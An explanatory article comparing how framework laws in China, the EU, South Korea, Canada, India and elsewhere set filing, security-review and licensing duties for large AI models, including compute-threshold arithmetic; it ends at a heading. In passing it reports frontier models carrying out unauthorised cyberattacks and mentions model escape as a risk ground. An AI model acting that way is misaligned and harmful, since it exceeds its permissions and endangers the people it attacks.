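# Filing and security-review requirements for large AI models under framework laws

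## What framework laws, filings and security reviews are

A framework law is a statute that sets out the aims of a policy and gives ministers or agencies the power to settle the details later. Several governments now regulate artificial intelligence this way. In the years after the law passes, officials decide which AI models it covers, what a company must submit before launch, who examines a model for dangers and what happens if the model fails. China has been doing this the longest for large AI models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The European Union and South Korea each have a broad AI statute (the AI Act and the AI Basic Act), and several American states have passed narrower laws.

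Framework laws long predate AI. Witnesses to the Scottish Parliament's *Inquiry into Framework Legislation and Henry VIII powers* disagreed on what to call them, offering "skeleton", "shell", "headline", "enabling" and "jellyfish". The committee's working description was a law that sets out principles, omits most of the detail of how they will take practical effect, and gives ministers or others broad powers to fill the gap. Lawyers call such a law the parent act and the rules officials make under it secondary legislation. One act can contain both framework and detailed provisions. The EU's AI Act, which takes up 144 pages of the Official Journal, is a framework only in places.

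### Who writes which layer

The Chinese rules on generative AI make a good running example, because each layer is a separate document with a different author.

The top-level statute is the Cybersecurity Law, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, amended in October 2025. The new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, according to the Library of Congress in *China* (2026). It also directs the state to "strengthen risk monitoring and assessment and security regulation", in the translation given in *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents. Article 20 does not specify what companies must submit or to whom.

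Government bodies write the implementing rules, which have two ranks in China. The State Council, the central government's cabinet, issues regulations, and ministries and agencies, alone or jointly, issue lower-ranking "provisions" and "measures". The most important rule here is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that seven national authorities issued it jointly. Article 17 requires a service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people to go through a security assessment and a filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs this procedure. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) places agency rules of this sort fairly low in China's legal hierarchy, but they are binding, and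 agencies do most of their day-to-day regulating through them.

The Measures do not define an adequate assessment. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, does so by setting requirements for training data, testing and monitoring after launch. Specialists on a standards committee write such documents, and the "T" in the number marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory. Pi and colleagues still call it the de facto benchmark for large-model filings, so it largely determines what a successful filing contains. The EU has a code of practice with a roughly similar status.

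The last level is guidance, which consists of notices, templates and answers to common questions that the regulator writes alone and can change quickly. For example, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) announces newly filed services, gives running totals (1,245 services filed by 31 October 2026, and 955 applications registered) and reminds operators to display the name and number of the model they use. Guidance can have more influence than its rank suggests. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a law firm's guide for foreign companies, traces the split between "filing" and the lighter "registration" to these notices and to regulatory practice.

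In China, the Interim Measures came more than two years before Article 20, so the layers did not appear from the top down. The Measures rest on older cybersecurity and data statutes. A general AI law has been on the State Council's legislative plan since 2023, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as not yet enacted.

### Five procedures that people confuse

News reports use the names of these procedures loosely. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (October 2026) described Chinese AI companies as working under "a licencing regime", although the Chinese term, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. Asking whether the provider has to wait and whether the authority can refuse clears up most of the confusion.

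Under a notification requirement, a company must inform an authority but can go ahead without waiting for a reply. The authority may ask questions or penalise a company that fails to notify it. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a provider to tell the European Commission when a model meets a certain threshold. In the United States, the CLEAR Act, a bill that Senator Schiff's office (2026) announced in February, would require a notice to the Register of Copyrights before the public release of a new generative model, with a summary of the copyrighted works used to build it.

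Developer registration applies to the company, not to individual models. New York has passed a law providing for it. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, would apply it to "large" developers, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, explains as those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would also have the government license the outside organisations that check the largest developers. The models themselves would not need a licence.

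Filing is the Chinese procedure, and it is more demanding than the English word suggests. The provider submits papers on the company, a technical description and a report on its own security testing. For a large model, it also submits items such as lists of blocked keywords and sets of test questions. Local offices of the regulator then consult with the provider and test the model, often over several rounds. The service may open to the public only after the provider receives a filing number. Pi and colleagues therefore classify the system as approval before market entry, and in practice it is hard to distinguish from a licence.

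An application that only calls someone else's filed model through a software connection (an API) goes through application registration at the local office instead, which is a shorter procedure without the same substantive approval. China also keeps an older filing list for algorithms, including those that rank and recommend content, and that list held 5,822 entries by November 2025. Totals for "registered AI" in China can therefore differ by thousands depending on which list a writer counts.

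A public register does not by itself control which systems can be used. UK central government departments must publish records of the algorithmic tools they use, but no regulator checks the entries, and a department can run a tool that it has never recorded. Pi and colleagues examined the entry for a tool that two English police forces planned to use to grade the risk of domestic abuse. In the 2022 record, the forces promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 they had not added one, and the entry also did not show that the project was on hold.

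A security review is an examination of a model's risks by a public authority or someone acting for one. It may be part of a filing or separate from it. Shortly before June 2026, an American executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (the most capable of their time), according to a news story on ArcaMax. Bills in Congress differ on who should conduct reviews. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations. China's "security assessment" is a report that the provider prepares or commissions and officials then read, so it is not itself a security review.

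A security review produces findings, but stopping a model takes a separate power, which legislators can make very narrow. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill circulated by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Under the draft, the Department of Commerce could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. If officials took no action under such a law, the developer could release the model.

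Under a licence, a company needs official approval to release a model, so it cannot go ahead if officials don't respond. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each covered model's release. A licence can also apply to the company. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal under which any AI company would need a public charter, and high-risk systems would need separate federal approval. Neither proposal is law, and the charter plan is not yet a formal bill. Hashim and colleagues think that the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. If they are right, reviews that are voluntary in form already work somewhat like licences for the few companies involved, even without a statute.

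| Procedure | What the provider hands in | Must it wait? | What the authority can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | A statement that a model exists or meets a threshold, sometimes with a short summary | No | Nothing |
| Developer registration | Particulars of the company | Not for each model | Nothing about a model |
| Filing (China) | A dossier with a security assessment, test sets and other papers | Yes, until the filing number arrives | The number, and so the public launch |
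| Security review | Test results, or access to the model | Depends on the law; some reviews are voluntary | Nothing, unless the law adds a power to stop the model |
| Licence | An application with the proof that the law demands | Yes | Permission to release, export or operate |

Governments can use filing and licensing requirements together. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them AI, to its export-control list. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), 26 would need an export licence and 14 could not be exported at all. Until the list is final, exporters must register each transfer beforehand. ChinaTalk's interpretation is that the ministry wants the data to decide what to license.

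### Models, compute and weights

A large model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer adjusts step by step as it processes enormous quantities of text, images or other data. The biggest Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, have at least two trillion. Legal texts often avoid the word "large". EU negotiators used the term "foundation models" in December 2023, but the term in the final AI Act is "general-purpose AI models", according to the law firm CMS. The definition, which the European Commission reproduces, depends on whether a model can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and fit into many different products, not on size alone.

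Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The FRONTIER Act would call anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations a frontier developer. A current AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about 116 days. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model, though it is only a crude indicator of capability.

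A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines. Many Chinese companies release models this way so that other developers will build on them. Most of the best-known American models are closed, meaning users send requests to the company's servers and never hold the weights. The difference matters for every procedure in the table because a company can switch off a service on its own servers but cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

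The EU's AI Act also treats a model differently from an "AI system", which the model becomes part of once an interface is added. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024) explains that legislators drew this line deliberately, and that most of the Act sorts systems by the risk of their use, while a separate chapter places duties on suppliers of general-purpose models. China makes a similar distinction in a different way. Its algorithm list concerns what a service does to its users, while its large-model filing, as Pi and colleagues describe it, concerns the training data and controllability of the underlying model.

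Legislators regulate AI models because a fault in one can surface in products from companies that had no part in training it and may know little about how it was trained. In China, for example, the voice assistant in Mercedes-Benz cars uses a model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Volvo's assistant also uses a ByteDance model. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give both as typical of foreign companies, which usually find it easier to connect to a Chinese model that has already gone through filing than to file their own. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office (2026) made a similar case for an American transparency bill, arguing that the public generally cannot find out what data these models learned from or how developers tested them, though banks and health services may come to rely on the models' answers. An authority that examines a model once doesn't have to repeat that work for each product, but it still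 has to look at the products, because the same model can be harmless in a car's navigation and dangerous in a clinic.

### Why a legislature might leave the detail for later

Legislatures usually delegate the details of a framework law for the sake of speed. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) recalled in December that two years earlier the public knew AI mainly for looking things up and making pictures, while frontier models now work through complex problems unaided and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. A detailed AI statute written in 2024 would have been designed for the wrong kind of model. Delegated powers let officials change a threshold or add a category without a new bill, and they move the technical drafting to people who have time for it. Britain makes about 3,500 instruments of secondary legislation a year, and only around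 1,000 of them need Parliament's consideration, according to the library guide *What is secondary legislation?*. China's filing system has also grown through delegated powers. It began in 2022 with algorithms that recommend content and added chatbots a year later. The 133 services newly filed in September and October 2026 included one built to interact as if it were a person and three that run on the user's own phone.

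## How specific duties are added to a broad law

What officials can add to a law later depends on what the legislature put in it. Some AI laws contain little more than a statement of policy. Others create a duty and leave officials to decide by decree who has it. Canada's government once proposed a law that did not define the systems it would regulate. A company can therefore learn much more about its obligations from some of these statutes than from others.

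### China: a policy clause

Article 20 of China's Cybersecurity Law covers AI research and risk monitoring in two short paragraphs. In *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the grammatical subject of both paragraphs is "the state". The article is in a chapter on support and promotion, between provisions on opening up public data and on cybersecurity education.

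Article 25 of the same law requires sellers of key network equipment to have it certified or tested before they sell it, and the internet regulator publishes a catalogue of the equipment concerned. Article 20, by contrast, requires nothing of companies, so they cannot break it. The higher fines that came with the same amendment, up to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) for ordinary network operators according to the Library of Congress, are for breaches of older cybersecurity duties.

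Lawmakers added the AI article late. Members of the legislature's Standing Committee, local governments and members of the public had asked that the revised law address AI, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025). Zou Xuegeng, a law professor in Beijing, argued in the newspaper Guangming Daily that the amendment put principles from earlier rules on synthetic media and generative AI into statute (English version in Cowhig, *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, 2026). Zhang Yanlai, a lawyer, sees the amendment as a foundation for future safety rules, according to the machine-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025). Both readings are plausible. Regulators now have a statute to cite, but it gives them almost no guidance on what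 to require.

### South Korea: a duty whose reach a decree sets

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires the operator of a covered AI system to identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, and to have arrangements for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The operator must then submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. A system is covered if the compute used to train it reaches a threshold set by presidential decree. The minister specifies in a public notice how to carry out the duty and what to submit.

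Suppose a company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The Act establishes a safety duty that depends partly on training compute. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, which this model exceeds, but the duty applies only if the system also meets two conditions, on how advanced and how risky it is. The notice covers the report itself. The minister can rewrite the notice alone, but a new threshold needs cabinet approval. Only the National Assembly could add a different kind of duty, such as waiting for approval before release.

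The Act treats "high-impact" AI in a similar way. It lists areas such as health care, energy, hiring and loan decisions, and lets the government add others by decree if they seriously affect people's safety or basic rights. Its sanctions are light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000). A company that violates Article 32 can be fined only if it disobeys an order to stop or correct the violation. The government has also promised a grace period before it imposes fines.

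### Canada: a law without a defined subject

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. Those responsible for a "high-impact system" would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased output, keep records, publish a plain-language description and notify the minister if the system was likely to cause material harm. The bill defined a high-impact system as one that met the criteria in regulations, which the cabinet would write after the bill passed. Fines could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater, so members of Parliament had to consider heavy fines without knowing which companies they would apply to.

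As criticism grew, the government tried to clarify which systems would count as high-impact. In March 2023, the ministry published a paper that gave examples, including software that screens job applicants, and said it expected the regulations to take about two years. In November 2023, the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that named seven classes of high-impact system, among them systems used in hiring, health care and policing. Parliament was still working on the bill when the session ended on 6 January 2025, and the bill lapsed.

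Delegation probably slowed Bill C-27, although it is meant to save time, because much of the debate on the AI part concerned what that part would cover. The bill also contained a contested privacy law, so the missing definition does not explain all of the delay.

### Where Japan, Taiwan and Vietnam fit

Three other Asian laws fall between the Chinese clause and the Korean Act, or go slightly beyond the latter.

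| Law | What the statute itself requires | What it leaves for later | Penalty in the statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (in force January 2026) | Nothing from companies; the state is to monitor risks and supervise security | Everything a company must do | None for this article |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act (fully in force September 2025) | Businesses must cooperate with government AI measures | Guidelines and a national AI plan | None |
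| Taiwan, AI Basic Act (promulgated January 2026) | Principles for government; warnings on products that authorities classify as high-risk | The risk classification and each ministry's sector rules | None |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | Risk management and a report to the minister for systems above a compute threshold; other duties for high-impact and generative AI | The threshold, the method of compliance and further high-impact areas | Up to 30 million won |
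| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence (in force March 2026) | Providers classify their own systems by risk and notify the ministry of medium- and high-risk ones before use; high-risk systems need a conformity assessment | The list of high-risk systems, the procedures and the level of fines | Administrative or criminal sanctions |
| Canada, AI and Data Act (lapsed January 2025) | Risk assessment, records and notice of harm for high-impact systems | The meaning of "high-impact" and the detail of the duties | Up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, and more for the gravest offences |

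Japan's law addresses businesses, but a firm that declines to cooperate faces no sanction. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then give guidance or advice. Taiwan's Act mostly instructs the government. It makes the digital ministry responsible for a risk classification, which other ministries use to write rules for their own sectors, so a hospital and a bank may have quite different duties under the same statute.

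Vietnam's statute goes further than South Korea's by requiring a provider to determine its system's risk class and notify the ministry before anyone uses the system. For some high-risk systems on a list drawn up by the prime minister, an outside body must also certify the system first. This delegated power affects how many companies face a barrier to market entry, because each addition to the list creates another barrier.

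### What officials cannot add

Officials have only the powers that a higher law gives them. South Korea's constitution allows presidential decrees on matters that an Act delegates "with the scope specifically defined", which helps explain why Article 32 sets compute as the measure instead of letting the president choose the models. The European Union's treaties reserve the "essential elements" of a law for the legislature, so the European Commission may update a compute threshold where the AI Act allows it but may not create a new class of regulated companies.

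China's limits on agency rulemaking matter more here because agencies wrote nearly all of its AI rules. *Regulating AI in China* (2024) classifies the Interim Measures on generative AI as third-tier "departmental rules". Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, such rules may not add to people's obligations without a basis in a higher law or a State Council decision. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, the only penalties they can create are warnings, public criticism and fines up to a limit that the State Council sets.

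The rule on licences is stricter. Article 14 of the Administrative Licensing Law allows statutes to create licences. Where no statute exists, State Council regulations may do so, as may State Council decisions when necessary. Article 15 gives local legislatures a narrower power and lets provincial governments create temporary licences for up to a year. Article 16 lets departmental rules set out how to implement a licence that a higher law has already created, but not add one. Article 17 bars any other official document from creating licences. The Cyberspace Administration of China therefore cannot create a licence on its own authority. Article 23 of the Interim Measures, which requires providers to obtain a licence where a statute or State Council regulation calls for one, evidently reflects this limit.

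### Is a Chinese filing a licence?

Article 2 of the Licensing Law defines a licence as an agency's permission to carry on a particular activity, given after the agency examines an application. Whether filing meets this definition depends on whether one looks at the written rules or at how officials apply them.

Article 17 of the Interim Measures borrows its filing procedure from the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. Under Article 24 of those rules, a provider files within ten working days after it starts offering the service, and under Article 25 the regulator must accept a complete filing. A regulator that followed this text would learn about a service only after it had launched and would have no grounds to object to its quality.

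Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024, found that Chinese officials apply requirements in practice before they are written into law. Officials held back the filing of public-facing generative AI products until they were satisfied with how the models behaved in testing. One lawyer said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

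Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, tried to settle a disagreement between two specialists. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, had written that regulators ran the process more like a licensing regime, by withholding acceptance. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang had reported that, according to lawyers, many firms now only had to register their security assessments with local offices and did not need a licence. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's account of the large-model procedure, while Zhang's description fits the lighter route better. The ten-day rule and lighter paperwork still apply to ordinary algorithms, and Bit Wise's sources called that filing largely a formality.

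Chinese scholars have argued over the same point in the language of administrative law. Liu Tianlong's *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025) sorts their views of algorithm filing into four groups:

- Filing is a licence in substance, because an unfiled product may not enter the market.
- It is an official confirmation, which tells the public that the provider has met the requirements.
- It is a notice, which the authority must accept if the papers are in order and which leaves the provider liable for any harm.
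- It is a "factual act", in which officials collect information without changing anyone's rights.

Liu chooses the last and rejects the licence view, arguing that officials check only the form of the papers and that prior approval would hold back technology. But later in the article, Liu recommends strict review and "hard" prior approval because enforcement after the event could come too late. It is hard to see how prior approval could leave a provider's rights unchanged. Liu's premise about formal checks also fits algorithm filing much better than the large-model procedure.

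Wang Youhai's *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径* (2023) covers filing across Chinese administration, where about 110 statutes and 270 State Council regulations mention it. Wang treats filing as a type of administrative act that the law has not yet given a standard form, and disagrees with the view that it is a "factual act". For Wang, a proper filing creates a duty to supply information and does not forbid the activity, and "filing-style licences" are among the practices that harm businesses. By that test, the large-model filing procedure is in effect a licence. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), a study of generative AI filing, proposes a similar remedy, which is to confirm that the authority's job is to receive the papers and review procedure.

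The classification affects a provider's deadlines and its ability to challenge a decision. Under the Licensing Law, an agency normally has 20 working days to decide, with a possible extension of ten. It must give written reasons for a refusal and tell the applicant about the right to appeal or sue. A provider going through repeated rounds of testing has no comparable timetable and may never receive a refusal to challenge. Bit Wise's lawyers pointed out that a company cannot really fail, because it adjusts the model and tries again.

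The State Council could remove the doubt about the filing requirement's legal basis without waiting for a new AI statute. Its 2000 regulation on internet information services already requires commercial websites to get a licence and non-commercial ones to file, and a site that has done neither may not operate. A filing requirement can therefore lawfully bar an activity if a rule of high enough rank provides for it. According to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), the State Council plans to revise the rules on internet information services. If the revision covered generative AI, the filing requirement would have a much firmer basis.

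### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology set requirements for AI models without any legal basis, in an advisory to online platforms. It said that anyone offering an "under-tested" or unreliable AI model to Indian users would need the government's explicit permission and would have to label the output as possibly unreliable. The ministry asked platforms to report within 15 days on what they had done. Days earlier, an answer by Google's Gemini chatbot about Prime Minister Narendra Modi had angered ministers.

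The advisory cited the Information Technology Act and the 2021 rules under it, which set conditions for platforms that want protection from liability for what their users post. Neither contained a system for approving AI models. Start-up founders and investors protested, and within days the minister of state, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said on social media that the permission requirement was meant for large platforms and not for start-ups, although the advisory made no such distinction. On 15 March, the ministry replaced it with a version that kept the labelling requirement but dropped the permission requirement.

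No court ruled on the first version, so its legal force remained unsettled. The episode shows that an agency can quickly announce something that looks like a licence requirement and leave companies unsure whether they must comply. Public protest checked the agency, as a parliamentary vote or a judge normally would.

### China's planned AI law

China's State Council listed a draft general AI law for submission to the legislature in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans. The 2025 plan dropped the draft and referred only to advancing legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, as Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, noted in a commentary translated by Geopolitechs (2025). In October 2025, Caixin Global called the comprehensive law "stalled" and interpreted Article 20 as part of a shift towards separate, more flexible provisions.

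The language then became firmer again. In March 2026, the head of the legislature's Standing Committee promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). On 11 May, the State Council and the Standing Committee published their plans for the year. According to Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026), the State Council would "accelerate" comprehensive legislation, while the Standing Committee told the bodies concerned to continue research and drafting and would schedule a review "as circumstances allow". The legislature sets the timetable, so its more cautious wording is the better guide to timing.

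The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, then made two statements. The headline of IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), published on 31 July, promised faster work on the AI Law, but the remarks it reported dealt with risk monitoring, emergency response and the effects of AI on jobs. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the commission's department for innovation and high technology, told reporters that the government would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation, alongside laws on data, computing power and algorithms. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, a Vietnamese report, adds that Wang promised transition periods, sector-by-sector trials and regular reviews to amend provisions that no longer fit. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

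A day later, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no unified national AI law. Bills in China normally go through three readings, and the year's plan makes even the first depend on circumstances, which gives little reason to expect quick passage.

Meanwhile, scholars have written their own versions, which have no legal force. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes one from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which would create a dedicated regulator and licences for high-risk AI. A statute could lawfully create such licences. A scholars' draft of March 2024, which Liu quotes, keeps the word "filing". Providers of "key" AI would file within seven working days of learning that the authorities had designated them, and the regulator would have 30 working days to accept the papers or ask for more.

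Local legislatures are also drafting AI laws. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news agency Xinhua's magazine 瞭望, lists bills in Jiangsu, Guangdong, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi, Xiamen, Hangzhou and Guangzhou, four years after Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI laws. Most of the bills gather existing national requirements, such as algorithm filing and model assessment, into one text. Some add new duties. Jiangsu's draft would require providers to explain algorithmic decisions in fields such as health care and finance to affected people who ask. Hangzhou's draft would require officials to guard against employers using AI as a pretext for dismissals. People the magazine interviewed wanted national law to settle who is liable when AI causes harm and who owns training data, because a city cannot decide either for the whole country.

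### Flexibility and its costs

In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues for adding rules piece by piece. He says AI is used so differently across industries that a single statute written now would end up as a set of empty principles. Narrow rules can deal with known problems, and court cases and local experiments can supply material for a general law once officials understand the technology better. Dai Xin, of Peking University's law school, thinks the legislature should concentrate on the framework. He argues that a statute should identify the values the whole industry must take seriously and settle who decides what, and by which procedure, so that the details could change without reopening those questions.

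Frederico Costa, head of AI and data policy for Asia-Pacific and Japan at Amazon Web Services, praises South Korea for much the same reason. He told a conference that duties work best when standards and guidance are already in place, the Korean news agency Newspim reported (Shim Jae-min, 2026). He argued that by devoting the first year to guidance, South Korea had given companies and officials time to work out what compliance meant.

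Costa also cited a survey that counts against leaving duties open. The consultancy Strand Partners found that more than two-thirds of European companies were unsure which obligations applied to them, and that those companies tended to cut their planned AI investment by about 20%. Amazon sells cloud services to such companies and has an interest in lighter rules. Europe's rules are also among the most detailed anywhere, so the survey cannot show that framework laws cause more uncertainty than long ones. Bit Wise's interviews are more direct evidence, though they cover few people and date from 2024. Lawyers who guided companies through Chinese filing found that requirements differed between companies and could change within three months. Some were unsure how many "security assessments" a company faced.

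Vague rules have some use as signals. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that China's AI measures give the public little protection and mainly help the industry, by spreading information and coordinating the people involved. On that reading, a clause like Article 20 can matter to investors and local officials even though no company can violate it, but the signal does not help a person harmed by a chatbot.

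The other objection is that skeleton bills move power from Parliament to ministers, because members vote before they know what the law will do. A committee of Britain's House of Lords made this complaint in its 2021 report *Democracy Denied?*, and it applies closely to Canada's bill. In China, the legislature has even less say in the rules, because an agency issues its departmental rules and then sends them to the State Council for the record (a procedure also called *bei'an*). Even Zhi, who favours moving step by step, wants algorithm filing and security assessment to rise from departmental rules to a higher legal rank within three to five years, to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce.

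These objections are weakest against a statute like South Korea's. The National Assembly decided what companies can be required to do and left the compute threshold and the reporting format to officials, who can change both quickly. The Assembly also chose training compute as the measure, though. If compute stops being a good guide to which models are dangerous, officials can change the threshold by decree, but using a different measure would probably require an amendment to the Act.

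## Which models are covered

Governments use compute, parameter counts, world rankings, company revenue and the audience a service reaches to decide which models a law covers. South Korea's officials can change a compute threshold by decree. Because the criteria differ, a single chatbot can face the European Union's strictest duties for models, fall outside California's frontier law, and need a Chinese filing only if the public can use it.

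### The EU's two compute lines

The EU's AI Act places duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and further duties on providers of the most advanced ones. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no number, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative threshold. A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large body of data typically takes about that many operations. A model that only turns speech into text falls outside the definition because its task is narrow, even if its training used 10^24 operations.

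The Act classifies a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes this of any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. One criterion for designation is the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

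A provider can contest the compute presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that its model lacks the presumed capabilities, for example with benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. Safeguards don't help its case, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control. The extra duties apply until the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the arguments. California's law has no equivalent exception, so a model above its threshold is a "frontier model" even if it performs poorly.

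### How to count training compute

For large language models of the simplest kind, the Commission accepts a short approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. During training, the computer runs each token forward through the model to make a prediction, then works backward to find how each parameter should change. For each token, the forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass takes roughly four, for a total of about six.

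For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 operations. That is more than twice the EU's threshold and less than a quarter of California's threshold of 10^26. To reach 10^26 with the same number of training tokens, the model would need about 417 billion parameters.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at half that speed, would train the example model in about 56 days. Under either method, the estimate must be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. If the true figure were 30% lower than the estimate, the example model would still be above the EU line, but a model estimated at 1.2 ×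 10^25 operations would fall below it.

The formula covers only the main training run, while the EU generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities before release, including compute used to generate private training data. If a developer has a model write 100 answers and trains it on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Suppose the example model writes 30 trillion tokens of practice text and its developer trains it on a tenth of them. Writing the text takes only forward passes and adds about 6 × 10^24 operations. Training on the tenth adds 1.8 × 10^24, which brings the total, including the main run, to roughly 3.2 × 10^25.

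Compute used for safety testing, failed experiments and training separate models that score answers does not count toward a model's total. When a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model, a technique called distillation, the parent's compute does not count either. A distilled model can therefore inherit much of its parent's ability while staying below the threshold. Separate rules apply when another company modifies a model after release.

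### Sparse models and China's draft export list

The Commission offers the formula only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many of the largest recent models are sparse. In the usual sparse design, called mixture of experts, the developer splits much of the network into parts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The other parts add no operations for that token, so the formula works for such a model only with the number of parameters active for each token.

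Under Alibaba's naming convention, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for example, has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them for each token. Training it on 40 trillion tokens (a figure assumed here for the arithmetic) would take about 2.3 × 10^25 operations. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 5.8 × 10^26, which is 25 times too high and well past California's threshold. A dense model with 400 billion parameters has a sixth as many as Alibaba's, but training it on the same text would take about four times the compute.

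China's draft export-control list of October 2026 uses compute and parameter counts side by side. Its entry for frontier models would apply to the core technology of any large model that meets one of three tests:

- at least 10^26 operations in training;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a "global leading" level of capability, which a note explains as a place in the world top ten.

As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was estimated to have crossed 10^26, according to ChinaTalk. The research group Epoch AI estimated the largest at roughly 2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. Four Chinese models had crossed 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and the Alibaba model above. So for now, the parameter test would matter far more in China than the compute test.

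ChinaTalk considers total parameters a much better proxy than compute for the Chinese frontier, because Chinese developers are short of chips and build sparse models, whose compute totals understate their capability. That is a fair reason to include the parameter test, but parameter count is also a design choice, so a developer could stop just short of 2 trillion. ChinaTalk expects that some might.

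The ranking test is the vaguest. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and it accepts top-ten places for overall performance, specialised skills, global usage, safety, training efficiency "or others". A fairly weak but very popular model could qualify on usage alone. Because a model's rank depends on what competitors release, a developer can't know before training whether its model will qualify. The test's one advantage over the other two is that it keeps pace with the field without revision.

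### Company revenue in California and New York

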